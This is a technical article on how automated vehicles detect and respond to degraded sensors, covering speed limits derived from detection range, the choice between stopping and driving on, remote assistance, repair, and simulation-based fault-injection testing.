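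The same car can have different labels for different combinations of faults. It may be fail-operational after losing one camera, fail-degraded after losing two, and fail-unsafe if a film of salt dulls all of them without triggering an alarm. The label also depends on which part of the system an engineer is considering. A camera that shuts down cleanly may be fail-safe while the car as a whole is fail-degraded.

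Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one without unreasonable risk. They argue that a minimal risk condition (MRC) is not always a safe state, because a car stopped in a fast lane may have taken its least bad option and still be in serious danger.

To drive safely in a degraded mode, the software must determine which parts of the driving task it can still do. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposed that the car keep a working description of its operational design domain (ODD) and shrink it when the car loses a capability. The remaining conditions are the "restricted operational domain". Brettin and colleagues explain that if a sensor fault shortens the car's detection range, the car can continue within this smaller domain but not in the full one.

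One way to apply the idea is to list how far the car must see for each manoeuvre. Following a lane at 50 kilometres an hour might need 31 metres of clear view ahead, and crossing a main road might need 70 metres to each side. If mud cuts the view to the left to 40 metres, the software removes that crossing from its permitted manoeuvres and looks for a route without it. Colwell built a proof of concept on a research vehicle. The approach depends on an accurate estimate of what the sensors can still detect, which is hard to get when a sensor has only a thin film or slight blur.

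The car must also be able to stop within the smaller domain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities a car needs to keep driving in a degraded state from those it needs only to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC). A car with one working forward radar might be able to make a controlled stop behind the vehicle in front, but it should not drive another 20 kilometres.

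### A speed limit from the remaining view

If a fault shortens the view ahead, the car can compensate by slowing down. It must be able to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle. For speed *v*, reaction time *t*, braking *a* and detection range *R*, this means

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *R*

The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts braking, and the second is the braking distance. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

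*v* = *a*(√(*t*² + 2*R*/*a*) − *t*)

Suppose the system takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s². With a sensor range of 100 metres, the car can travel at up to 26.4 metres per second, or 95 kilometres an hour, and still stop within that range. If dirt cuts the range to 40 metres, the maximum speed falls to 16 metres per second, or 58 kilometres an hour. At that speed the car travels 8 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking.

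The range has fallen by 60%, but the speed limit has fallen by only 39%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The next table shows how the limit changes if the software reacts more slowly or the road is slippery.

| Detection range | 0.5 s, 4 m/s² | 1.5 s, 4 m/s² | 0.5 s, 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 95 km/h | 82 km/h | 76 km/h |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 60 km/h | 58 km/h |
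| 40 m | 58 km/h | 46 km/h | 47 km/h |
| 20 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h | 32 km/h |

Slush often dirties the sensors and makes the road slippery at the same time. If both the sensors' range and the tyres' grip fall, the limit drops from 95 to 47 kilometres an hour.

The car needs time to slow to its new limit. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 95 to 58 kilometres an hour takes about five seconds and 110 metres, during which the car is driving too fast for its view. Braking at 4 m/s² halves the time and the distance but gives the driver behind less warning.

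The formula also assumes a single, sharp detection range, but a real sensor may detect a lorry at 100 metres, a pedestrian at 40 and a loose tyre at 20. The limit should therefore be based on whichever object the car must avoid on that road is hardest to detect. Even then, some detections will come late. If a car travelling at 58 kilometres an hour detects a stationary pedestrian at 30 metres instead of 40, the moderate braking assumed in the formula will only slow it to about 32 kilometres an hour before it hits them. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² would stop it within 24 metres on a dry road, which leaves some margin, but much of this disappears in the wet.

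The car needs more room when other road users are moving. It takes 4.5 seconds to stop from 58 kilometres an hour, and in that time a cyclist at 18 kilometres an hour travels about 22 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 62 metres. The sensors must therefore cover the lane ahead and anything that could enter it from the side. If an oncoming car is in the same lane at the same speed, and both brake equally hard, the two need 80 metres between them, twice the 40 metres that one car needs to stop.

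Slowing down can make a poor view to the rear more dangerous. For example, a self-driving car might move into a faster lane ahead of a car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour, whose driver takes a second to react, brakes at 3 m/s² and ends up one second behind. The self-driving car needs a gap of about 57 metres to the car behind if it is doing 90 kilometres an hour, but about 99 metres if a fault has made it slow to 60. A single speed limit for all faults would therefore be a mistake.

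### How long can the car wait?

ISO 26262 has terms for two time limits, one for reacting to the fault and one for driving on afterwards. The first, the "fault tolerant time interval", is the shortest time between a fault occurring and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must both detect the fault and respond to it in less time than this.

Suppose a car that steers by its front camera loses the picture as it enters the same 500-metre bend at 100 kilometres an hour. If it goes straight on with 0.9 metres to spare beside it, it leaves its lane after 30 metres, or 1.1 seconds. A timeout that detects missing frames after 0.1 seconds, followed by a 0.3-second switch to another camera, takes 0.4 seconds in total, which is fast enough. The 10-second persistence check that removes many false alarms would be too slow here, though it may suit a film that builds up over an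 hour.

If the system cannot reach a safe state within the interval, ISO 26262 provides for "emergency operation", which keeps the risk acceptable until it can. The "emergency operation tolerance time interval" is the longest time the system can spend in emergency operation without unreasonable risk. For a car that has lost one sensor, the main concern is usually that another will fail before the car stops.

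If the remaining sensor fails at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of losing it within a short time *T* is roughly *λT*. Suppose it fails on average once in 10,000 hours and the designers accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing it before the drive ends. Then *T* can be at most 0.1 hours, or six minutes, which is long enough to drive 8 kilometres at 80 kilometres an hour. These figures are illustrative, and ISO 26262 does not set one time for all cars.

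Failure rates for electronics are a poor guide if spray caused the first fault. If slush can cover the remaining sensor about once an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of only 0.04 seconds. The car cannot reach a shoulder in that time, so it needs a plan that stays safe if it loses that sensor too. It might drive slowly enough to stop on a path it has already checked, or keep in reserve a sensor that spray does not affect.

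The cause of the first fault matters more than the number of sensors still working. A car that loses a camera's picture to a loose cable on a dry day may be able to reach a depot, but if slush has blacked out the camera, the car should assume that slush will block its other cameras too.

### Stop now or drive on?

Stopping the car does not slow the traffic around it. On a motorway where traffic moves at 120 kilometres an hour, another vehicle could hit the stopped car at that speed. If the damaged car is still travelling at 58, the closing speed is 62 kilometres an hour and the collision has about a quarter of the energy.

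Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, argue that most research covers only what happens until the car stops, although someone still has to decide what to do with it next. They collected nearly 30 reasons for stopping and worked through five of them as branching scenarios, in two sessions with up to eight people. Many of the scenarios ended with the car moving again for a while, sometimes with part of the automated driving system still defective, because it had stopped somewhere too dangerous to stay.

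A simple comparison adds up the risk over time. Driving on is the better option if

*dT* + *qC* < *sW*

*d* is the risk per minute of degraded driving, *T* is the driving time, *q* is the chance of a second fault on the way, and *C* is the expected harm if it happens. On the other side, *s* is the risk per minute of standing still and *W* is the wait for help. The sum should also include any risk from the manoeuvre.

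No published data give these values for robotaxis with faulty sensors, so the numbers below are invented. Each minute stopped in a live motorway lane counts as 1 unit of risk. Each minute stopped on the shoulder counts as 0.1 units, plus 1 unit for the manoeuvre to get there. Each minute of degraded driving counts as 2 units, and a second fault would add 100. The next exit is three minutes away, and help takes 30 minutes to arrive.

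| Choice | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 30 |
| Pull over to the shoulder | 4 |
| Drive to the exit, second fault once in 10,000 hours | 6 |
| Drive to the exit, second fault once an hour | 11 |

In this example, stopping on the shoulder is the best choice and stopping in the live lane is by far the worst. If there is no shoulder, driving to the exit is safer than stopping in the lane, even in slush. A longer wait for help can change the order. If help takes two hours, waiting on the shoulder carries 13 units of risk, and driving to the exit becomes slightly safer, even with frequent second faults.

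Moving a stopped car again also carries risk. Kröger and Brettin warn that the remote operator could lose the connection halfway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers who had got used to a stationary car might not expect it to pull away. They note that sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. They suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all on roads where it could not stop with acceptable risk.

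That rule is strict because it could keep the car off long bridges, tunnels and roadworks. A milder version would let the car use such roads only while its sensors are in good condition. If a sensor were worn or dirty, the car would leave the road before reaching the bridge.

### The case for stopping early and the danger of stopped cars

The best argument for stopping early is that the car may be unable to measure how degraded its sensors are. Detectors for blur and thin films are unreliable, and some driving models plan as though the hidden part of the road were empty. A car that stops early also has more choice about where to stop, and can pull into a service area rather than having to stop later on a bridge.

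The argument against stopping is that most stops happen among other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) cites reports from municipalities and public records of automated vehicles that obstructed traffic, interfered with emergency crews and made access harder for passengers and pedestrians. It also finds that current safety designs lack ways to interpret human authority or respond to instructions, such as a police officer waving a stopped car out of the way.

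San Francisco's emergency responders counted dozens of cases of interference by robotaxis. In an early case in April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire tried to use the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish lorry, but a driverless Cruise robotaxi had stopped in that lane. The engine could not get past until the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry.

A more serious case showed that pulling over can be worse than staying in place. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as its fallback required, and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

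Neither case began with a dirty or broken sensor, but a sensor fault can trigger the same stop or the same manoeuvre to the kerb when the car is least able to check what is around or underneath it. The Cruise crash in particular counts against a rule that a car should always leave the traffic lane.

Counts of such events may also miss some unsafe stops. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the UN rules, pointed out that their text did not require a report when a car reaches its MRC in an unsafe place.

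On balance, the evidence favours looking early for a place to stop rather than stopping immediately. On weak evidence of a fault, the car can slow down, wash the sensor and choose a route with good places to stop. It should stop immediately in its lane only when it cannot see a safe path to anywhere better. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that every design remain able to make a controlled stop throughout the fallback, in case the road floods or another part fails on the way.

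### A fouled side camera on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving at 90 km/h in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, in a country that drives on the right. Slush covers the rear-facing camera on its left side, and washing does not remove it. The lidar on that side still detects vehicles, but only within 40 metres.

The view ahead is intact, so the car can stay in its lane without slowing down much. It should not overtake, because moving left in front of a vehicle doing 130 kilometres an hour needs a gap of 57 metres, which is more than the car can see. Moving right needs only the sensors on the right, which still work, so the car moves into the right-hand lane, increases its distance from the vehicle in front and heads for the next exit or service area.

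The shoulder is now next to the car, so it can pull over without crossing another lane if the slush thickens. If it takes the exit, however, it may have to turn at the end of the slip road into a road with traffic coming from the left. A vehicle approaching at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 69 metres during a five-second turn, so the self-driving car needs an exit with traffic lights, or a service area where it can wait.

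If the slush had covered the right-hand camera instead, the car would have to change lanes towards the side with the blocked camera to reach the shoulder. The vehicles in that lane are often lorries travelling at similar speeds. If the car slows to 80 kilometres an hour and a lorry approaches from behind at 90, the car needs a gap of only about 26 metres, under the same assumptions about the driver behind. A 40-metre view from the lidar may therefore be enough for this lane change. The car must also check the shoulder for a parked vehicle or a person before driving onto it.

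### The same fault on a city street

Suppose mud covers the right-hand camera of a car approaching a city junction at 30 kilometres an hour. The car plans to turn right across a cycle lane. It takes about four seconds to start the turn and clear the lane, and a cyclist at 20 kilometres an hour travels 22 metres in that time. The car therefore needs to see at least 22 metres behind it on the right.

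Turning more slowly does not help, because the car would block the cycle lane for longer. If the light is red, the car can wash the lens while it waits. If the wash fails and no other sensor covers those 22 metres, the car should go straight on and find a route that avoids right turns across cycle lanes.

Pulling over is harder when the car must cross a cycle lane to reach the kerb. Passengers getting out on the right could also open a door in front of a cyclist. The car might do better to continue slowly to a car park or a street without a cycle lane.

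If the car has to stop in its lane, a crash from behind would probably be less severe than on a motorway, because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stationary vehicles. Kröger and Brettin still advise moving the car out of traffic if possible. In a narrow street, a stopped car may block the only way through for an ambulance.

How the car should respond to a faulty side camera depends on where it is driving. On the motorway, it can often keep going as long as it stays in its lane. In the city, stopping is safer than on the motorway, but the car needs to see to the side for almost every turn or stop at the kerb.

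### Help from a remote operator

Robotaxi companies rely on people in control centres when a car needs help. In remote assistance, a person gives the ADS information or advice while it keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. Waymo says its "fleet response" staff respond to requests from the car and can suggest a path, but the car remains in control. A Zoox worker gave similar guidance while the robotaxi that had driven into smoke was reversing out.

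A remote operator has to work out what happened, check on the passengers and surroundings, and establish whether the cause has gone. Kröger and Brettin warn that this work may come suddenly after a long quiet period and that the operator may be responsible for several cars at once. The operator usually gets most of their information from the stranded car itself. If mud covers the side camera, it blocks the operator's view too, so they can help judge what to do but can't supply the missing view.

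Remote driving also depends on the connection. If the signal drops while an operator is driving a car through conditions that the ADS cannot handle, neither the operator nor the ADS can bring the car to a proper stop. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. For a car with a faulty sensor, that means checking that it can perform this manoeuvre using only the sensors that still work.

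A car that has stopped in a bad place can still be moved cautiously. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) describes a remote operator asking the automated driving system to use its remaining capability to reach a better spot nearby at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. At that speed the car can stop almost at once, but it takes a minute to travel 100 metres and would be exposed for a long time while crossing a motorway lane.

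Bad weather can also overload the control centre. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs two minutes of help every 50 hours, the centre has 40 minutes of work an hour, less than one person's time. If slush makes each car call every two hours, the work rises to 1,000 minutes an hour and needs at least 17 people.

Waymo had a comparable problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across parts of San Francisco. Its cars could treat dark lights as four-way stops, but some asked for confirmation first. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. The sensors were working, but a snowstorm that dirtied every car's cameras could cause a similar backlog of requests.

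### Recovery and return to service

If remote help is not enough, the operator can send a crew to clean the sensor, drive the car by hand or tow it away. Waymo uses roadside assistance teams for this. A car that can still drive safely may return to its depot without passengers, which avoids a roadside repair or a tow. Waymo's cars also have a second computer that can stop them if the main one fails.

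Driverless lorries have fewer places to stop than cars and may be hours from a depot. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in Texas, has described a fault management system that monitors the vehicle and pulls it onto the shoulder if it cannot continue safely. In the United States, a human driver must put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes of stopping on the shoulder, but a driverless lorry has nobody on board to do this. Aurora and Waymo asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal truck safety agency refused in 2024, then granted Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025.

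These accounts describe equipment and procedures but not results, such as the share of sensor faults that end in a wash, a remote fix, a tow or a return to base, or how long cars wait at the roadside. Kröger and Brettin think the experience of control centres at companies such as Waymo and Aurora would be highly valuable if the companies shared it.

Technicians have to calibrate a new camera before the car can return to the road, because the new lens and housing sit at a slightly different angle. They can place a target at a known position and compare that position with the camera's measurement. An error of 0.1° shifts a target 10 metres away by only 17 millimetres but misplaces a car 100 metres away by 17 centimetres, so the check needs an accurately placed target and a level floor. Comparing the camera with the lidar on a short drive afterwards can reveal an error that the workshop missed.

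Technicians diagnosing an intermittent fault need the images and error messages recorded when it occurred. They may have to shake the connector, spray the housing or heat the camera to reproduce it. If they find nothing, clearing the alarm would return the car to the road with the same fault, so the operator can instead replace the part anyway or keep the car on easier routes while it collects more data.

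Someone then has to approve the car for normal service. SAE lists verifying that a vehicle is ready and repairing it among a fleet operator's tasks. A sensible release check would confirm that the original fault is gone, that the calibration is correct, and that the software has lifted the restrictions for that fault but kept any others. For example, a car with a new camera but a weak lidar should still not return to full speed.

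## How can behaviour from fault to repair be tested?

A test of a fault detector usually ends when the alarm sounds, and a test of an emergency manoeuvre ends when the car stops. A car could pass both tests and still turn across a lane it can't see, stop on a level crossing, or leave the workshop with the fault unrepaired. The stages also affect one another. A late alarm leaves fewer places to stop, and a poor record of the fault makes it harder to repair.

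Many simulated drives are too short to include more than the first stages. Ceccarelli and Secci's 2,700 drives came to about 80 hours, or less than two minutes each. In *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles* (Matos, 2025), the car had three minutes to reach its destination. Slush can take more than three minutes to cover a lens.

### One fault, from first splash to workshop

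A complete test might look like this example, with illustrative numbers. An empty robotaxi is driving through a city at 50 kilometres an hour, 12 kilometres from its depot, when slush starts to cover its front-left camera. The covered share of the image grows steadily from zero to 60% over ten minutes. If the car kept its speed, it would travel 8.3 kilometres in that time.

Other testers can repeat the test only if they can recreate the dirt exactly. One method gives each pixel a fixed number between 0 and 1, similar to its neighbours' numbers, and covers every pixel whose number is below the target coverage. If the numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a target of 0.3 covers 30% of the image. As the target rises, the same patches grow outwards instead of flickering. The simulator then applies a model of dirt on glass to the covered areas.

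The simulation also has to model how washing the lens affects the dirt. In this test, the camera's washer nozzle is blocked, so the pump runs but the lens stays dirty. In a companion test, the nozzle works, and the car should wash the lens and carry on. Without the companion test, a car that drove to the depot whenever it detected dirt would get a perfect score.

To set a deadline for the alarm, the tester first finds out how much dirt is dangerous. The car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, so the tester places a simulated pedestrian 31 metres away, at several positions in the camera's view, and adds dirt until the camera's object detector starts to miss the pedestrian. Suppose this happens at 15% coverage, which the slush reaches after two and a half minutes. Lidar may still detect the pedestrian, but the car can no longer rely on the camera as a backup. The car therefore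 has to raise the alarm and start driving more cautiously before the two and a half minutes are up.

Several routes and speeds may be safe, so the test should list what the car must not do instead of prescribing one response. The car may wash the lens up to three times. After that, it must treat the camera as impaired, slow to 40 kilometres an hour, and avoid any turn that needs the camera's blocked view unless another sensor covers it. The simulator creates situations where that view matters, such as a cyclist arriving from the left at a junction.

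Four kilometres before the depot, the same slush cuts the range of the left-hand lidar to 20 metres. The tester sets this second fault to occur at a fixed place, as Matos did, so that fast and slow cars meet it on the same stretch of road. At 40 kilometres an hour, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so it must slow down further and pull into the next suitable place, such as a car park. A crew tows it from there to the depot. In a version of the test without the second fault, the car should reach the depot by itself.

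A simulator can't test the repair, so technicians do that part on a real car. The tester blocks the nozzle, dirties the lens and the lidar window, turns the camera by 0.2°, and gives the technicians the fault record from the simulated trip. Wiping the lens clears the picture, but if the nozzle stayed blocked, the car would soon need to come back for repair. The turned camera imitates a knock during cleaning and would cause errors in the measured positions of distant vehicles. The release check has to catch both the blocked nozzle and the turned camera.

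| Stage | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes with a clean lens | Normal driving | Any alarm or restriction |
| Growing dirt | Alarm and first restrictions before 15% coverage | A later alarm, or none |
| Washing | At most three attempts, then restricted driving | Endless washing, or an all-clear with dirt on the lens |
| Restricted driving | No collision, near miss or traffic violation | A manoeuvre that needs the hidden view |
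| Second fault | A stop in a suitable place off the road | Driving on to the depot, or stopping in traffic with a better place in reach |
| Arrival | A complete fault record, and no new trips | Missing data, or a new passenger |
| Repair and release | Release once the lens, nozzle, camera angle and lidar window are all in order | Release with a fault left, or restrictions that remain after a full repair |

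A run passes only if all seven stages pass. If each stage succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 7% of runs would still fail.

### What to measure

Besides a pass or fail, each run should produce figures that let testers compare one version of the software with another.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time to the alarm, from the first dirt and from the dangerous level |
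| Distance driven undetected | Distance covered in the same two periods |
| Conflicts and rule violations | Near misses, collisions and traffic violations per trip |
| Safe endings | Share of trips that end at the depot or in a suitable minimal risk condition (MRC) |
| Needless stops | Stops per 1,000 hours with clean sensors, and stops for dirt that a wash would have removed |
| Faulty releases | Share of planted faults still present when the car returns to service |

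When dirt builds up gradually, a test needs two figures for the delay in detecting it, one measured from the first splash and one from when the dirt becomes dangerous. Suppose the alarm sounds 200 seconds after the first splash and 50 seconds after the dirt became dangerous. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car has driven 2.8 kilometres without detecting the dirt, which was dangerous for the last 700 metres. The two figures are the same when a camera suddenly goes black.

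Counting violations per kilometre can make a car that stops safely look worse than one that keeps driving and commits more violations. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes an early fault injection tool for the CARLA simulator that measures traffic violations and accidents this way. A car that commits one violation and stops safely after a kilometre has a rate of 1, while a car that commits six violations over the full 12-kilometre trip has a rate of 0.5. Counting violations per trip avoids this problem.

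AVFI also measures "mission success", the share of trips that the car completes within a fixed time. This suits a healthy car, but a car that correctly pulls over with a blocked camera fails its mission. FADE, a tool that Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) present in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, has the same problem. It counts a safety violation if the car does not reach a destination that it reached without the fault. Matos improves on this by treating running out of time as a separate, safe kind of failure, but a car stopped in a fast lane still gets the same label as one in a lay-by.

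Each faulty run also needs a matching run without the fault, because driving software sometimes crashes the car even with perfect sensors. Testers can get the same traffic in both runs by reusing the simulator's random seed, a starting number that fixes its random choices. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) proposes running 100 drives without added faults and the same 100 with them, then attributing the extra failures to the faults.

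Comparing only the total number of crashes with and without a fault can hide part of its effect. Suppose the car crashes in 10 runs without the fault and 16 runs with it. The difference is 6, but the fault may have caused 9 crashes and prevented 3 others by changing the car's timing. FADE compares each faulty run with the matching clean run and counts a violation only if the clean run had none.

### Choosing among thousands of runs

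The slush test covers one fault on one route. Eight faults at four severities, starting at five points, on six types of road and in three kinds of weather, make 8 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 3 = 2,880 runs. At 20 minutes each, they would take 40 days on one computer running in real time, or less than a day on 50 computers. Adding a second fault, chosen from the other seven and starting at one of five points, raises the number to 100,800 runs, which would take the 50 computers four weeks.

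Five starting points are also a coarse sample. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) studies memory errors in OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Its simulated drives last 60 seconds, or 6,000 time steps, and the harm from an error can depend on the step at which it occurs.

Testers can reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of conditions at least once, so that, for example, each fault is tested on each type of road. This takes at least 48 runs instead of 2,880, but it can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a dirty left camera at a junction in the rain.

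Another approach is to work out in advance when an error would matter. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) uses a hazard analysis of OpenPilot to decide when to inject faults. The injected faults include mud and snow on the camera.

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, automate the search for dangerous moments. Their tool, DriveFI, calculates a safety margin:

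*δ* = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop)

*d*(safe) is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path, and *d*(stop) is the distance the car needs to stop. A statistical model called a Bayesian network predicts how an error would change the car's motion a moment later. DriveFI uses these predictions to select errors that would reduce the margin, *d*(safe) − *d*(stop), from a positive value to zero or less.

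In one example, another car cut in and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the self-driving car could no longer brake in time. The same error on an empty road would probably have done no harm.

Testing all 98,400 errors on the researchers' list would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 in less than four hours, and 460 of them proved hazardous in simulation. They occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search, because the random injections included single flipped bits, which are often much milder than setting a command to its maximum.

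FADE uses a genetic algorithm, which improves its guesses over many rounds. For the slush test, such a search might work like this:

1. Create a few random versions of the fault, with different positions, opacities and growth rates.
2. Run each version and compare it with the clean drive. FADE scores a version higher if the car comes closer to a collision or strays further from its clean path.
3. Keep the highest-scoring versions, mix their settings and change some at random.
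4. Repeat until the best versions stop changing. FADE stops when its top four stay the same for three rounds.

Automated searches can find weaknesses that ordinary benchmarks miss. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found a range of failures in a driving system that had scored 100% on a CARLA benchmark. Its search covered bad weather and sensor faults such as a blocked camera.

The search needs a different goal for each stage of the slush test. To test detection, it could look for the dirt pattern that lets the car drive furthest without an alarm, because looking for near misses will not reveal dirt that the car overlooks on a quiet road. The settings also need realistic limits, or the search may find dirt patterns that don't occur on real roads.

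### What existing tools cover

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, late 2026) uses a language model to write the test programs. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, late 2026) bypasses the sensors and corrupts the information that perception software passes to the car's control software. The table compares these two tools with the older ones.

| Tool or study | What it injects | What it tests | Where a run ends |
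|---|---|---|---|
| AVFI | Sensor, timing, hardware and neural network faults | A network that drives with one camera | End of the trip or time limit |
| DriveFI | Processor errors and wrong values in the software | Baidu's Apollo and Nvidia's DriveAV | A hazard or recovery |
| FADE | 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults | Apollo | End of the traffic scenario |
| Matos | Lost or noisy lidar, satellite positioning and motion data | Autoware, an open-source driving system | Destination, failure or three minutes |
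| FaultGene | Late or lost frames, misaligned sensors, computing errors | One modular system and one simple steering network | End of a manoeuvre |
| Nascimento and colleagues | Missed, false, misplaced or late objects | Simulated cars at a junction without signals | End of the crossing |

Possenti and colleagues also mention CarFASE, an open-source simulator of faults and attacks that runs on CARLA too. Its demonstration on OpenPilot used changes in brightness and "salt-and-pepper" noise (random black and white pixels).

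None of these tools covers a car's behaviour through to repair, and most stop well before that because they were built to find out whether a fault makes the car drive badly. Matos acknowledges that the Autoware experiments tested no method for detecting faults or reducing their effects, and used only permanent faults. The journal version, *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), describes a supervision layer that should detect when a critical sensor drops out and bring the car to a safe state. In the experiments, when the lidar stopped sending data, the car kept driving until it hit something.

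Matos tested two kinds of fault in each of five sensor signals at five places on the route, in 50 runs. All 25 control runs, with only normal sensor noise, ended safely. Losing the lidar led to a collision in all five runs, while severe lidar noise made the car stop in all five. Noise may be safer because it looks like an obstacle or a fault, whereas missing points can look like an empty road. The car coped with every fault in satellite positioning, probably because Autoware mainly found its position by matching lidar scans to a map. Matos could not test the camera because Autoware's traffic light recognition did not work reliably.

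One run per case is not enough, because the same fault at the same place can lead to different outcomes. With severe noise in the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car turns, the first run at a right turn ended in a safe stop. Five repeats at the same place ended in three collisions and two departures from the lane or route.

Lidar faults also caused the most violations in FADE's tests of Apollo. Across 100 traffic scenarios for each fault, FADE found an average of 95 violations with a tilted lidar and 0.6 with a tilted camera. A broken camera lens caused 34, blur 25 and dust 2. Apollo relies on lidar to locate obstacles, so tests of a car that relies more on cameras could produce a very different ranking.

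Camera faults still mattered at traffic lights, where a reddish tint made Apollo mistake green for red and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow for green. FADE's totals count such errors together with collisions and missed destinations, and Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to future work. The totals also come from a search for bad cases, so 95 violations in 100 scenarios does not mean that a tilted lidar causes a violation 95% of the time.

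The same fault can be minor or serious depending on the manoeuvre. In Yuan and Kurdahi's tests, a modular driving system that lost 10% of camera frames had a success rate of 94% when following another vehicle but only 55% when overtaking. At 1% loss, the rates were almost 100% and 97%. A test on a quiet, straight road could therefore miss most of the danger.

FaultGene's language model turns a normal driving scenario and a description of a fault into a test program. After the model was trained on 600 examples, about 89% of its programs for the modular system compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without that training. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that FaultGene cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. But the generated tests can be too easy. With 10% of frames missing, the car succeeded in 62% of the generated overtaking tests, compared with 55% of the hand-built ones.

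Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with injected errors. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, late data and errors in direction all made collisions significantly more likely. Linear drift, a type of position error, reduced the smallest distance to other vehicles but didn't significantly increase collisions, so measuring near misses can reveal a danger that counting crashes does not. Because the errors are injected after perception, this method can't test whether a car detects dirt on its lens or washes it off.

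### From the simulator to the road

A simulator can run thousands of complete trips, including crashes, but its results depend on how realistically it models the dirt, the traffic and the car. Other kinds of test can check some of its assumptions about them.

| Test | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Rare combinations, crashes and long trips | Simplified faults and traffic |
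| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, overloads and restarts on the real computer | The outside world is still simulated or recorded |
| Test track | Real mud, washing, braking and towing | Few runs and staged hazards |
| Workshop exercise | Whether technicians find planted faults | Staff may know that it is a test |
| Public road | How often faults, false alarms and failed repairs occur | Serious faults are rare and too dangerous to stage |

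In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on the kind of computer it would use in a car. In Yuan and Kurdahi's set-up, a workstation simulates the road and sends up to six camera streams to a small Nvidia computer ten times a second. The computer returns 100 driving commands a second, which move the simulated car. Such a test can show, for example, that a dirt detector works but slows down the steering software. Lambertenghi and colleagues also use the term "hardware-in-the-loop" for their replay of recordings, which is an open-loop test.

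On a test track, the 12-kilometre trip could be four laps of a 3-kilometre circuit, with soft dummies in place of pedestrians. Real slush is best for testing the washer but hard to apply the same way twice. Testers could instead add digital dirt to the live images, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did on a street. Their program ran between the sensors and the driving software, which needed no changes. For the slush test, such a program would also need a signal from the washer, because the washer can't remove digital dirt. A second computer could monitor the clean images and stop the car in an emergency.

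Tian and colleagues checked some of FADE's results on a real car running Apollo. They covered parts of the lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted and moved the lidar, and pointed a strong torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users. In five rounds of ten cases per fault, they reproduced an average of 60% of the simulated failures with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with a misaligned lidar and 92% with strong light.

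These figures show that many of the simulated failures also happened on the track. But the researchers repeated only cases that had failed in the simulator, so they could not have found the opposite error, in which the simulated car succeeds and the real one fails. That error is more dangerous, and it happened with the Passat that finished with simulated raindrops but not with real ones. A better check would repeat a random sample of both simulated successes and simulated failures on the track.

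Road driving is the best source of data on false alarms. A company can run a new dirt detector on its whole fleet without letting it control the cars. People then check a sample of the images, including some that raised no alarm, to find the dirt that the detector missed. Maintenance records can show how often a car returns with the same fault.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the software completes 3,000 independent runs of the slush test without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. For *n* runs without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

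*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

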